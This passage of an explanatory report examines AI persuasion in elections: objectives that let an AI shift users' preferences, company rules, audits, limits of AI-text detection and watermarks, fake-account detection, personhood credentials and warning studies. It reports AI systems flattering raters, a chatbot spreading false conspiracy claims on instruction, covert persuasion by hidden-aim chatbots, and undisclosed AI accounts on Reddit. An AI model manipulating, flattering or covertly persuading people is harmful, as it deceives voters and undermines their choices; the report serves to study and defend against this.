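| Reward | 10 | 11 |
| Weight Nora gives the school after a year | 58 | 42 |
| Score if the baseline is her starting weight (60) | 10 − 0.5 × 2 = 9 | 11 − 0.5 × 18 = 2 |
| Score if the baseline is her weight without an assistant (40) | 10 − 0.5 × 18 = 1 | 11 − 0.5 × 2 = 10 |

Under the first baseline, assistant B has steered Nora away from her values, while under the second, assistant A has prevented her from adapting to higher prices. Neither baseline is clearly right, because the first would make ordinary learning a form of damage, and the second would make whatever would have happened anyway acceptable, even if a campaign of scare stories would have caused it.

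The second baseline is also hard to measure, because people who don't use assistants are becoming rarer and may differ from Nora in other ways. The penalty doesn't distinguish teaching from manipulation, since a true article about the school's finances might change her priorities by the same 18 points.

### Choosing whose preferences to serve

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem more generally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He values the first one at −100, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each further one at +100. His total is therefore 0 after two theories and +100 after three. If leaving him alone is worth 0, an AI that maximizes the sum of his satisfaction at each moment will convert him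 when it plans at least three steps ahead.

They compared eight objectives that a developer might choose instead.

| What the AI tries to satisfy | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The person's preferences at each moment | It converts Bob, because he later enjoys the theories |
| Their preferences at the end | It converts Bob even if it plans only one step ahead |
| Their preferences at the start | If Bob starts as a conspiracy theorist, it keeps him one |
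| The preferences they would have had without the AI | It can't help people improve on those preferences, and may still steer them |
| Their preferences at each moment, provided that the AI doesn't alter how these develop | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Their preferences at the next moment only | It may use clickbait, which costs users' trust later |
| One set of preferences that somebody has declared correct | Somebody has to choose the set |
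| Every set of preferences the person could come to have, none of which may judge the result worse than doing nothing | In Bob's case, it can only do nothing |

Every objective either allows influence that people may not want or makes the AI too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings resembles the second objective, because raters judge an answer after it has influenced them. A model can then earn a good rating by flattering raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information. This is consistent with the GPT-4o update of April 2025, which made the model flattering.

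The comparison covers eight candidate objectives and uses small examples with invented numbers, so it doesn't prove that a good objective is impossible. Carroll and colleagues point out that people manage to help one another acceptably without a theory of which preferences should count, and hope that AI assistants can too. A developer can stop rewarding the worst kinds of influence without having a perfect objective.

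### What the companies have promised

Companies also write rules for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec. The first version included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", according to Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* reports that the February 2025 version told the model not to help with the targeted manipulation of political views.

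OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec in October 2026 around five values, including human agency, which means people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the model should approach questions objectively by default. Users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular point of view, but the model shouldn't adopt one unasked to please a user. OpenAI admits that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

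The new version also addresses whose preferences count. The model may help users think about how they would feel on reflection, but must not treat its prediction of their decision "as a decision the user has already made" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). If Nora asks for a leaflet against the tax, the model can mention the clinic that the tax would pay for, but it should not write a weaker leaflet because it expects her to change her mind.

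In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits never to use system messages to deliberately make ChatGPT less objective, a promise that bears directly on elections. Mowshowitz reports that the October update left OpenAI's "red-line" principles, including this one, unchanged. The promise covers only OpenAI's own products, so it wouldn't stop another company from building a slanted assistant on the same model. It also covers only system messages, and a developer could introduce a slant through post-training instead.

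Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on character and judgement than on rules. Under the constitution, Claude should influence people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should treat it as a warning sign if it wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was influencing them. In the conspiracy experiments, however, Claude Opus 4.6 followed the researchers' prompt in 97% of conversations, and about two in five of its claims were false. Later models may do better, but publishing principles doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them.

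In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks for which it sets a critical capability level. Under the current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model reaches this level if it could change people's beliefs and behaviour so systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations that severe harm would probably follow. Google would then have to develop safeguards, which might include further training, monitoring and checks on users. Before releasing the model, it would also have to write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and get internal approval. Google DeepMind (2026) tests how well its models manipulate people and how likely they are to attempt it.

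Persuasion was one of four risks in the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets out the dangerous capabilities the company tests for before releasing a model. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from that list and said it would address the risk through the Model Spec, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

Rules of conduct apply to small harms as well as large ones, but they don't require OpenAI to hold back a model because it is too persuasive. Google's threshold could delay a release, but it may be too high to matter in a close referendum. A shift of 0.034 SD, as in the eight-week stealth experiment, could decide a very close vote, yet few people would call it a substantial change in beliefs. Google calls its threshold exploratory and may change it.

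### Checking the answers from outside

Outsiders can check these promises by asking an assistant the same questions every day and comparing the answers over time. Suppose it normally mentions the clinic in 60% of its answers about the tax, and this falls to 50% after an unannounced change. If auditors collected 100 answers before the change and 100 after it, chance alone would produce a difference this large about 15% of the time. With 1,000 answers in each period, it would do so less than once in 100,000 times.

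The audit would show that the answers changed and roughly when, but not why. The operator might have edited the system prompt, the developer might have updated the model, or the council might have dropped its plans for the clinic. Auditors can narrow this down by asking rival assistants the same questions. If all of them stop mentioning the clinic in the same week, news about the clinic is a likely explanation. If only one does, the auditors have good reason to ask its operator for the system prompt.

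Measured bias also depends on how questions are worded. OpenAI's own tests found little political bias when prompts were neutral or slightly slanted, but moderate bias when they were emotionally charged, according to *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views*. Strongly worded liberal prompts had the largest effect. An audit that asks only calm questions will therefore understate the bias an angry voter would see. Auditors should ask each question in several tones and from both sides.

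Direct questions may also miss stealth persuasion. The assistant in the eight-week experiment brought up basic income in about 3.4% of its conversations. Auditors who had 100 similar conversations about jobs and money would have a 97% chance of seeing at least one mention. They would need many more conversations to show that an ordinary assistant mentions it less often.

Auditors who use new accounts also can't see what an assistant tells Nora after months of remembering her worries. Volunteers could share their conversations, though they may not be typical users. An operator might recognise the auditors' accounts and give them balanced answers. Comparing answers over time won't reveal a slant that was there from the first day.

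### Models that anyone can alter

None of these measures restricts people who run their own models. Google acknowledges that releasing a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) may let others remove its safeguards. The first chatbot in the conspiracy experiments, a version of GPT-4o, shows how thoroughly further training can remove safeguards, although OpenAI has never released that model's weights. The AI-run campaigns that came to light in September 2026 relied on downloadable models.

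Persuasion is also hard to remove from a model before release, because it draws on abilities that users want. A model that can find and explain facts to teach someone how a tax works can use the same skill to talk them out of voting for it.

A careless developer can also give other developers less reason to be cautious. When Google judges whether a release is safe, it may consider that other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. This is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for the rest. Google says that some safeguards protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them.

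Still, a popular assistant already has an audience, which a campaign using a downloaded model has to find for itself. Rules against manipulation in the major assistants are therefore worth having, even though they do little against swarms of fake accounts.

### Deciding what counts as neutral

Rules and audits both need a standard of neutrality. Suppose nine economists estimate that the tax will cost the average house £140 a year, and one estimates £1,400. An assistant could give both figures equal space or describe £1,400 as an outlier. The Yes campaign would call the first answer misleading, and the No campaign would say the same of the second.

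OpenAI says it doesn't want its own view of what is good for society to determine which instructions its models obey, because it would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But OpenAI can't avoid every such judgement, since it has to decide what an objective answer looks like before it can train a model to give one.

Asking the public helps only up to a point. In 2025, OpenAI compared people's rankings of chatbot answers with those of a model applying the Spec and found that they agreed about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around a few subjects, including political content and criticism of conspiracy theories. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has also invited the public to comment on the 2026 version of the Spec. But a majority's idea of neutrality may be unfair to a minority, and each side in a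 referendum has an interest in how neutrality is defined.

Developers who sincerely try to be neutral can also get it wrong. If every major developer adopted the same definition of neutrality, a mistake in it would reach nearly all voters who use an assistant, and they couldn't detect it by comparing assistants. Developers can reduce this risk by publishing their definitions and keeping some differences between those definitions. A voter who gets the answer "£140" from one assistant and "between £140 and £1,400" from another at least has a reason to check the council's figures.

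## Detecting fake accounts and proving who is human

Rules built into popular AI assistants don't stop a campaign that uses its own copy of a model to run fake accounts. Platforms can try to detect AI-written text, look for accounts that act together, or ask account holders to prove they are real people. An experiment on Reddit shows how little people may notice without these measures.

### The AI accounts on Reddit

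University of Zurich researchers secretly ran AI accounts on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with about 3.8 million members, between November 2024 and March 2025. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments and received more than 100 "deltas", which users award to comments that changed their view. For some comments, a second model first used the other person's past posts to guess their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics.

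The forum bans undisclosed AI comments, but its volunteer moderators learned of the experiment only when the researchers wrote to them afterwards. The researchers reported in their draft paper that no user had raised the possibility that an AI wrote the comments. This is weak evidence that nobody suspected it, because a suspicious reader may leave without commenting. The researchers gave the moderators a list of 13 accounts. Reddit had already removed others, so it did better than its users at catching the experiment's accounts.

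The moderators told the forum about the experiment in April 2025 and complained to the university. They objected that the researchers had experimented on people without their consent, and had switched to personalised arguments without going back to the ethics committee. The researchers replied that they had read every comment before posting it, that asking for consent would have made a realistic test impossible, and that the public needed to know how persuasive such accounts are. The committee had advised them in 2024 to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding.

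The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter reviews, and the researchers decided not to publish. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands.

### A limit on recognising AI text

A text detector gives each text a score and labels it AI-written if the score is above a chosen cut-off. The area under the curve, or AUC, summarises how well the detector performs across all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen AI text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

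Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that no detector can do better than

AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2.

TV, the total variation distance, measures how different AI and human texts are. It is the largest gap between the shares of each that fit any one description. Suppose 60% of AI posts and 40% of human posts contain a certain pattern of phrasing, and no other description gives a larger gap. TV is then 0.2, and the AUC is at most 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68.

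The proof starts with a single cut-off, where the share of AI texts that a detector flags can exceed the share of human texts it flags by at most TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can therefore catch at most 21% of AI texts. Applying this limit at every cut-off and adding up the area gives the formula.

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most AI texts caught if 1% of human texts are wrongly flagged |
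|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.2 | 0.68 | 21% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

The theorem doesn't give a value for TV. Sadasivan and colleagues argue that TV shrinks as models get better at imitating people, and their estimates fell from the smallest version of GPT-2 to the largest. But GPT-2 dates from 2019, and they had to simplify its texts drastically to estimate TV. Post-training may also increase TV by giving chatbots verbal habits. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) mentions that AI models use the word "quietly" more than one might expect, and that detection companies look for such signs.

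### Many posts from one account

A platform rarely has to judge an account by one post. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, showed that the distance between human and machine text grows quickly with the number of samples a detector sees from the same source. Suppose the detector in the phrasing example reads 100 posts from each account and flags any account that uses the pattern in more than half of them. It would catch about 97% of the AI accounts and wrongly flag about 2% of the people, even though TV for a single post is only 0.2.

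The number of posts needed grows with 1/TV², so it quadruples if the distance halves. *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023), a survey, considers the earlier result too pessimistic because it ignores the number and length of the available texts. The Reddit accounts posted enough for a detector of this kind to have had a reasonable chance of working. A teacher with one essay, or a moderator with one comment from a new account, does not have that much text.

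The 97% figure applies only if each post is an independent draw. But people have writing habits, and someone who learned English from textbooks may use the suspicious pattern in nearly every post. Reading more of their posts would then only make the detector more confident in wrongly labelling them a machine. Chakraborty and colleagues also give a version of their result for dependent texts, but no version can help if a person's writing closely resembles the machine's.

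A platform needs to know whether a real person is behind an account, and even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not establish that. Nora's neighbour might ask a chatbot to turn her own opinion of the tax into a clear paragraph, and the detector would correctly flag the text even though she is a real person.

### Watermarks and labels

Developers can make their models' text easier to recognise by adding a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words. This increases the text's distance from human text, so the limit on AUC can be close to 1. When Claude could equally well write "overcast" or "grey", a random number normally determines the choice. Anthropic's method replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers see no difference, but anyone with the key can check whether the choices match the key's pattern too often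 to be a coincidence.

A watermark is easier to detect in a longer text. As a simplified example, suppose that the key selects one word at every free choice between two, and that human writing matches the key half the time while watermarked text matches it 60% of the time. Over 25 such choices, human writing averages 12.5 matches and watermarked text 15, a difference of only one standard deviation, which chance often produces. Over 400 choices, the averages are 200 and 240, a difference of four standard deviations. Factual text contains fewer free choices, so Anthropic's watermark is weaker there.

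Luis Rijo (2026) reports in the trade publication PPC Land that OpenAI's watermark catches about 80% of 200-token passages when the target is to flag no more than 1% of other texts by mistake. According to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*, 200 tokens is about 150 words. Most posts in a village group are shorter than that. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* describes text watermarking as an early technology with significant limitations.

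Watermarks are nevertheless spreading quickly, because EU rules have required AI providers to mark their output since 2 August 2026. Systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply (Ball, 2026, *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark*). The European Commission reports that 266 organisations had signed the accompanying code of practice by 18 November, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Anthropic.

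Images can also carry a provenance label, a signed note in the file that records where the image came from. *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic attaches such labels using C2PA, an open standard that Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers have adopted. OpenAI notes that uploading, resizing or taking a screenshot of an image can remove the label, so an image without one may still come from an AI.

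Anthropic's key can show only that Claude was probably involved in writing a text, not that a person or another company's AI wrote it. Puccetti's study for the European Commission, *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), compared five kinds of marking and detection and found that none met all the law's requirements. It also proposes a central service that would send a text to every participating company's detector. Such a service would need stricter cut-offs than a single detector, because if ten detectors each wrongly flag 1% of human texts, and their mistakes are independent, nearly 10% of human texts will be flagged by at least one.

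Anthropic's watermark contains nothing about the user, so it doesn't expose anonymous writers, but it can mislead readers about them. A translation by Claude carries the full watermark because Claude chose every word. If a voter wrote about the tax in Polish and posted Claude's English translation, anyone who treated the watermark as proof of a fake account would mistake the voter for a machine.

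### Accounts that are too alike

Platforms can also look at how accounts behave together, regardless of who wrote the words. Schroeder and colleagues explain that detectors of coordinated accounts generally look for activity so similar that the accounts are unlikely to be independent. This method doesn't require a platform to decide whether a post about the tax is true.

Suppose 10,000 accounts each share 20 of the 1,000 articles published in a month. If they chose at random, two accounts would have 0.4 articles in common on average. The chance that a particular pair shares at least five is about 1 in 40,000, but 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so about 1,200 pairs would share that many without coordinating. A detector that required at least eight shared articles would have only about a 3% chance of flagging even one pair by luck.

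Real people don't choose articles at random, though. When the council announces the tax, 200 villagers may post the same link within an hour because they all care about the school. Their accounts are all genuine even though they aren't acting independently. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that malicious coordination is hard to tell from real grassroots activity, which also comes in bursts. A fair detector therefore has to compare suspicious accounts with honest groups that are excited about the same news. No sample of such groups can be complete, because each campaign is about something new.

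On a real platform, nobody has a full list of the fake accounts, so nobody knows how many a detector missed. Simulations can supply part of this information. In *IO Factory*, by Olejnik and colleagues, the researcher knows which simulated accounts belong to the campaign and has a record of every post the simulated public encountered. Each run also has a matched baseline with the same population but no campaign. A detector could be tested on both. Any accounts it flagged in the baseline would be false alarms, and any campaign accounts it failed to flag in the other run would be misses. These error rates would hold for the simulated public, but real people may behave in ways that nobody programmed, so platforms would still have to check flagged accounts by hand.

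### Mostly honest accounts

A detector with low error rates can still flag more real accounts than fake ones. Suppose 1% of a platform's 100 million accounts are fake, and its detector catches 95% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of the real accounts. It would then flag 950,000 fake accounts and 990,000 real ones.

| | Accounts | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Fake | 1,000,000 | 950,000 |
| Real | 99,000,000 | 990,000 |

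Just over half of the 1.94 million flagged accounts belong to real people. The detector wrongly flags only one real account in a hundred, but real accounts outnumber fake ones 99 to 1.

The same detector's flags would be far more reliable in Nora's village group if thirty of the sixty accounts were fake. On average it would flag 28.5 fakes and 0.3 real neighbours, so about 99% of the flagged accounts would be fake. Platforms can therefore trust a detector's flags more when they have a separate reason to suspect a group, such as a moderator's complaint, than when they scan everyone.

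Platforms can also raise the cut-off. If a stricter setting catches 60% of the fakes and wrongly flags one real account in 10,000, the platform removes 600,000 fakes and 9,900 people but leaves 400,000 fakes in place. The right setting depends on what happens to a flagged account. Deleting 990,000 people's accounts in the week before a referendum would damage the debate more than most influence campaigns could. Schroeder and colleagues suggest a milder response: optional "AI shields" that label suspicious posts and let each user decide whether to hide them. They also want companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account and to have a process for handling false alarms.

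Outsiders would have to check the settings, because platforms have a reason to choose lenient ones. Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue, and they recommend public audits. But they warn that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

### One credential per person

Another way to deal with a flagged account is to ask for proof that a person is behind it. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Adler, Hitzig and colleagues from OpenAI, Microsoft, several universities and other organisations proposed a way to prove this without giving a name. The proposal relies on two things AI can't do well: appear in person as a human, and break modern cryptography.

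Nora would obtain and use a credential in these steps:

1. She visits an issuer, such as a government office, and shows that she is a real person. The issuer checks that it hasn't already given her a credential.
2. Her phone creates a long secret number. The issuer signs it in a sealed form, without seeing it.
3. When she joins the village forum, her phone combines the secret with the forum's name to calculate a pseudonym. The calculation can't be run backwards to find the secret.
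4. The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that proves a statement without revealing anything else. Here the statement is that an issuer has signed the secret behind this pseudonym.

If Nora tries to open a second account on the forum, her phone produces the same pseudonym and the forum rejects the account. On a newspaper's site, her phone uses the same secret to produce an unrelated pseudonym, so the forum and the newspaper can't tell that both belong to one person, even if they compare records. The issuer can't tell where she used the credential. A campaign that wants thirty accounts on the forum needs thirty people with credentials, no matter how many posts its software can write.

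The best-known working scheme is World, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded. Its device, the "Orb", photographs a person's irises to check that they haven't enrolled before. In October 2026 World made its identity app available in more than 150 countries, but users must still visit an Orb to prove they are human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). The World Foundation raised $52 million in July to expand the scheme on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*).

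World has also released free software for building zero-knowledge proofs into phone apps, with uses such as age checks (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). In October it offered banks a tool that combines credentials with checks for a live face, and it now verifies AI agents as well (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). These customers mostly want to prevent fraud. A village forum has less money and more reason to admit people who don't want their eyes scanned.

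The most immediate problem with requiring proof that users are human is that it excludes some real people. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identity documents, and that biometric checks create privacy risks. Suppose a forum where 2,000 adults are discussing a tax starts to require a credential to keep out thirty fake accounts, and 5% of the adults can't or won't get one. The forum loses 100 real participants. They are unlikely to be a random sample, since people without documents are often poor, old or recent migrants, and these groups may view the tax differently.

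The cryptography hides Nora's activity from the issuer, but it can't protect her data when she enrols, and a person can't replace an iris pattern after a leak. Spain's data protection authority ordered World to stop collecting biometric data there in March 2024.

Issuers also gain power over who may speak. A government that is the only issuer could refuse credentials to its critics, and a company could change its terms. Having several issuers reduces this danger but weakens the limit on accounts. With five issuers that don't compare their lists, one person could hold five credentials, so six people could open thirty accounts. If the issuers do compare lists, they become more like a single central register.

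### Real people who post supplied words

None of these defences settles how to treat real supporters who post messages written by a campaign's software. *Puppets or partners?* (Kunst, Bierwiaczonek and colleagues, 2026) calls this cyborg propaganda. In its example, a campaign uses an app to tell 5,000 supporters that it is losing the argument over a tax bill. Each supporter receives a different AI-written message in a suitable tone and posts it with two taps, and the subject is trending within minutes.

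Campaigns have paid for such tools. Act.IL, an early app for directing volunteers' posts, operated until 2022. Kunst and colleagues cite an investigation into LogiVote, a platform that writes unique comments for users to post from their own accounts and has confirmed clients in Israel, Georgia and Portugal. Neither case shows that the tools win votes.

A personhood credential can't stop this, because every supporter is a real person with one account. A watermark might show that an AI wrote the words, but many honest voters use AI to write. A coordination detector might flag the supporters for acting together, but citizens are allowed to do that, and a platform that removed them would also have to remove a trade union's letter-writing campaign. Kunst and colleagues argue that readers are deceived about where the message came from and how independent the posters are, even though they are right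 that the posters are human.

How badly this misleads Nora depends on what she wants to know. The 5,000 posts are evidence that people dislike the tax, since 5,000 people agreed to put their names to the message, though they may be only half a percent of a million voters. If she wants to know whether the tax will close the school, the posts give her no more information than the campaign's original message. The thirty fake neighbours gave her no information on either question.

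Kunst and colleagues consider whether the practice lets ordinary citizens pool their influence against elites who already dominate online debate, or makes them mouthpieces for instructions the public never sees. A supporter who reads the message, agrees with it and changes a sentence is acting much like someone who signs a petition, while one who taps twice without reading is letting the campaign use their account. A platform sees the same post in both cases. It could tell readers that 5,000 posts had one author only if it learned about the app from the campaign or an investigator.

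### The routes covered and the price of anonymity

Together the technical defences work best against swarms of fake accounts.

| Route | AI text marks | Coordination detection | Personhood credentials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm of fake accounts | Only if its model adds a watermark; the agents found in September 2026 ran on downloadable models | Yes, with false alarms | Yes, wherever the site requires them |
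| Invented journalists and institutes | Little, because real journalists use AI too | Little, because there are few accounts | Little: a credential proves that someone is a person, not that they are a journalist |
| Slanted or mistaken assistant | No, everyone knows that an AI wrote the answer | No | No |
| Planted web pages | Some help, if developers filter out marked text | Some help, if many sites copy one another | No, unless websites need them too |
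| Real supporters with supplied words | Little | May reveal the coordination, but it is usually legitimate | No |

Technical defences are strongest against fake accounts, where there is a clear intruder. Popular assistants reach far more voters than any swarm of fake accounts found so far, but for these assistants defenders have to rely on the developers' own rules and on audits.

Defences against swarms also reduce honest people's anonymity. Watermarks reduce it least, because they identify a model and not its user. Coordination detectors require records of who posted what and when, which a government could also use to map an opposition movement. Schroeder and colleagues warn that real-name rules might deter bots but would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers, and they prefer accounts that are verified yet anonymous.

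Credentials can provide that, but they also prevent honest users from opening a second account, and cryptography doesn't remove this loss. A nurse who has posted for years under one pseudonym may want a new account to report that her hospital is hiding deaths. The forum will refuse it, because the rule that stops a campaign from opening a second account also applies to her. The forum could allow everyone three pseudonyms, but then a campaign with 1,000 recruits could run 3,000 accounts.

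In a public debate about a tax, a forum could let anybody post and show how many of the people behind each opinion hold a credential. Nora would then see thirty posts against the tax and a note that two came from verified people. The fake neighbours would lose most of their influence, and the nurse could still post. However, readers would probably take her, and anyone else with a good reason to avoid the issuer, less seriously than a verified neighbour.

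## Preparing people and decision procedures

Besides screening out fake accounts, defenders can try to make voters harder to sway by warning or teaching them. They can also design the vote so that a source that sways people has less effect on the result.

### Suggestions that change the writer's mind

Suppose Nora uses a program that offers to finish her sentences as she writes to the council about the tax. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) tested such a program on 2,582 people who wrote short essays. As they typed, it suggested phrases of about 24 words, which they could accept by pressing Tab.

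*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both experiments. In one, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Some wrote without help, some got suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured the tests, and others read a list of the AI's arguments before they began. Compared with writing without help, the suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. The list moved them less, so learning new arguments can't explain the whole effect.

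Even the roughly 30% of people who accepted no suggestions shifted towards the AI's position. They chose for themselves whether to accept suggestions, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one. But people who disliked the tests were probably the most likely to refuse the suggestions, which would hide a shift rather than create one.

The other experiment used GPT-4 and measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. The AI's suggestions leaned liberal on the death penalty and genetically modified organisms, and conservative on fracking and voting rights for felons, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*. Opinions again moved towards the slant of the suggestions. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the AI would be biased and told others immediately afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift.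 Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that about three quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) found a similar shift with an older model, so the effect is probably real. Nobody knows how long it lasts, because participants took the surveys immediately after writing.

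### Warnings that halved persuasion

Other warnings have worked well. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had a chatbot argue with 3,208 Americans about housing or one of fifteen other political questions. Some participants first read a few sentences warning that AI models can be "prompted" to persuade or manipulate and may emphasise one side of an issue. The warning reduced the change in their views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). The average reduction was about 2 points on a 100-point scale. Telling people which side the chatbot would take gave no detectable extra protection.

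Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, compared two kinds of disclosure in a study where a campaign's chatbot argued for a policy to 1,500 UK adults. Without disclosure, the chatbot shifted people's views by 12.6 points out of 100. With a prominent label saying that they were dealing with AI, the shift was 13.1 points. It fell to 6.3 points when people also saw the chatbot's instructions, which included the side to argue for and an order to hide its aim.

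Nearly everyone in that experiment knew they were talking to an AI even without the label, which might explain why the label had no effect. But labels can also fail when readers can't tell that an AI wrote the message. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,601 Americans, who read an AI-written message about a policy. Only 31% of those who saw no label thought an AI had written it. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, with no detectable difference between readers told that the author was an AI, those told it was a human, and those told nothing. The AI label described the AI as an expert, which may have reassured some readers.

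Warnings about bias have had mixed results. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who held an economic misconception, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT then argued for the view that most academic economists hold. A general notice that AI can be biased, despite its developers' efforts, did not reduce persuasion. Persuasion fell by 28% when participants were told that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party and were shown facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive to that party.

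In Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues' *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted it slightly less than people who saw no banner, but they were about as sure they had been in the right and no more willing to apologise or make amends.

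### Why some warnings fail

The successful warnings told people that somebody might be trying to change their minds, or that the source was on the other side. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, and also DiGiuseppe and Robison, observed that people then argued back more. People can argue back only if there is an argument to resist. But a flattering chatbot agrees with its user, and a writing assistant puts its argument into the user's own essay. Williams-Ceci suggests that writers may adjust their opinions to match what they have written, or infer their opinions from it.

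This explanation fits the results, but nobody has tested it directly, and the studies used different models, topics and wordings. Science News likens the failed warning about the writing assistant to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Warning people that the assistant was set up to persuade them might have worked better. Researchers could test this by giving the same warning to users of chatbots and users of writing assistants.

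Nora could also write down her own view before she uses the assistant. Mor Naaman, the writing study's senior author, does this so that the initial idea is his own. It takes only a few minutes, but the experiments didn't test it.

The two warnings that halved persuasion also differ in who has to cooperate. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure depends on the campaign reporting its instructions honestly, and an operator who wants to hide a slant won't do that. A council could print Orchinik and Rand's general warning on every polling card without any operator's cooperation. That warning would have less persuasion to prevent where an assistant rarely argues, as in the field experiment by Velez and colleagues.

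Orchinik and Rand, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, measured opinions straight after one conversation. A voter who reads the same notice every day may stop paying attention to it, and neither study tested this.

### Doubting what is true

A warning can also make people less likely to accept accurate corrections. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, the chatbot was correcting errors and had instructions not to invent evidence. It completely reversed the view of 34% of the people who saw no warning, but only 22% of those who saw the strongest warning about party bias. A campaign that has been claiming the tax will cost £1,400 a year could use the same kind of warning to discredit an honest assistant that says it will cost £140.

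Orchinik and Rand found no significant drop in people's general trust in AI, which is encouraging. But trust in AI differs from willingness to accept an accurate correction, which they leave to future work.

Longer training has a similar problem. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a tutorial in which people play a language model going through training. Across 274 people, the tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%, although the estimate was only just statistically significant. If half of untrained people agreed to a request, a reduction of that size would mean about 37% of trained people did. Trained people were less likely to give money whether the chatbot was asking for a real charity or simply trying to extract money. Among those who did give, trained people gave more than untrained people to the charity and less to the chatbot trying to extract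 money. They may therefore have become somewhat more discerning, but these groups were small.

Labels on AI-made content can have the same drawback. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI-made images, and labels of various kinds reduced belief in the images' claims by 0.21 to 0.25 standard deviations. All the images were misleading, so the experiments can't show how labels would affect belief in an honest illustration. Research on news headlines suggests that labels might reduce it too. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) reviews studies in which people rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate even when they were true.

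### Teaching the tricks in advance

Prebunking teaches people about manipulation tactics or false claims before they meet them. Psychologists also call it inoculation, by analogy with a vaccine that contains a weakened germ. In the online game Bad News, for example, players produce misinformation to learn how it works.

Researchers evaluating such training have to distinguish better judgement from general suspicion. Suppose voters correctly reject 60% of false headlines and wrongly reject 20% of true ones. If training raises the first figure to 70% and leaves the second unchanged, voters have become better at telling true headlines from false ones. If it also raises the second figure to 30%, they have mostly become more suspicious.

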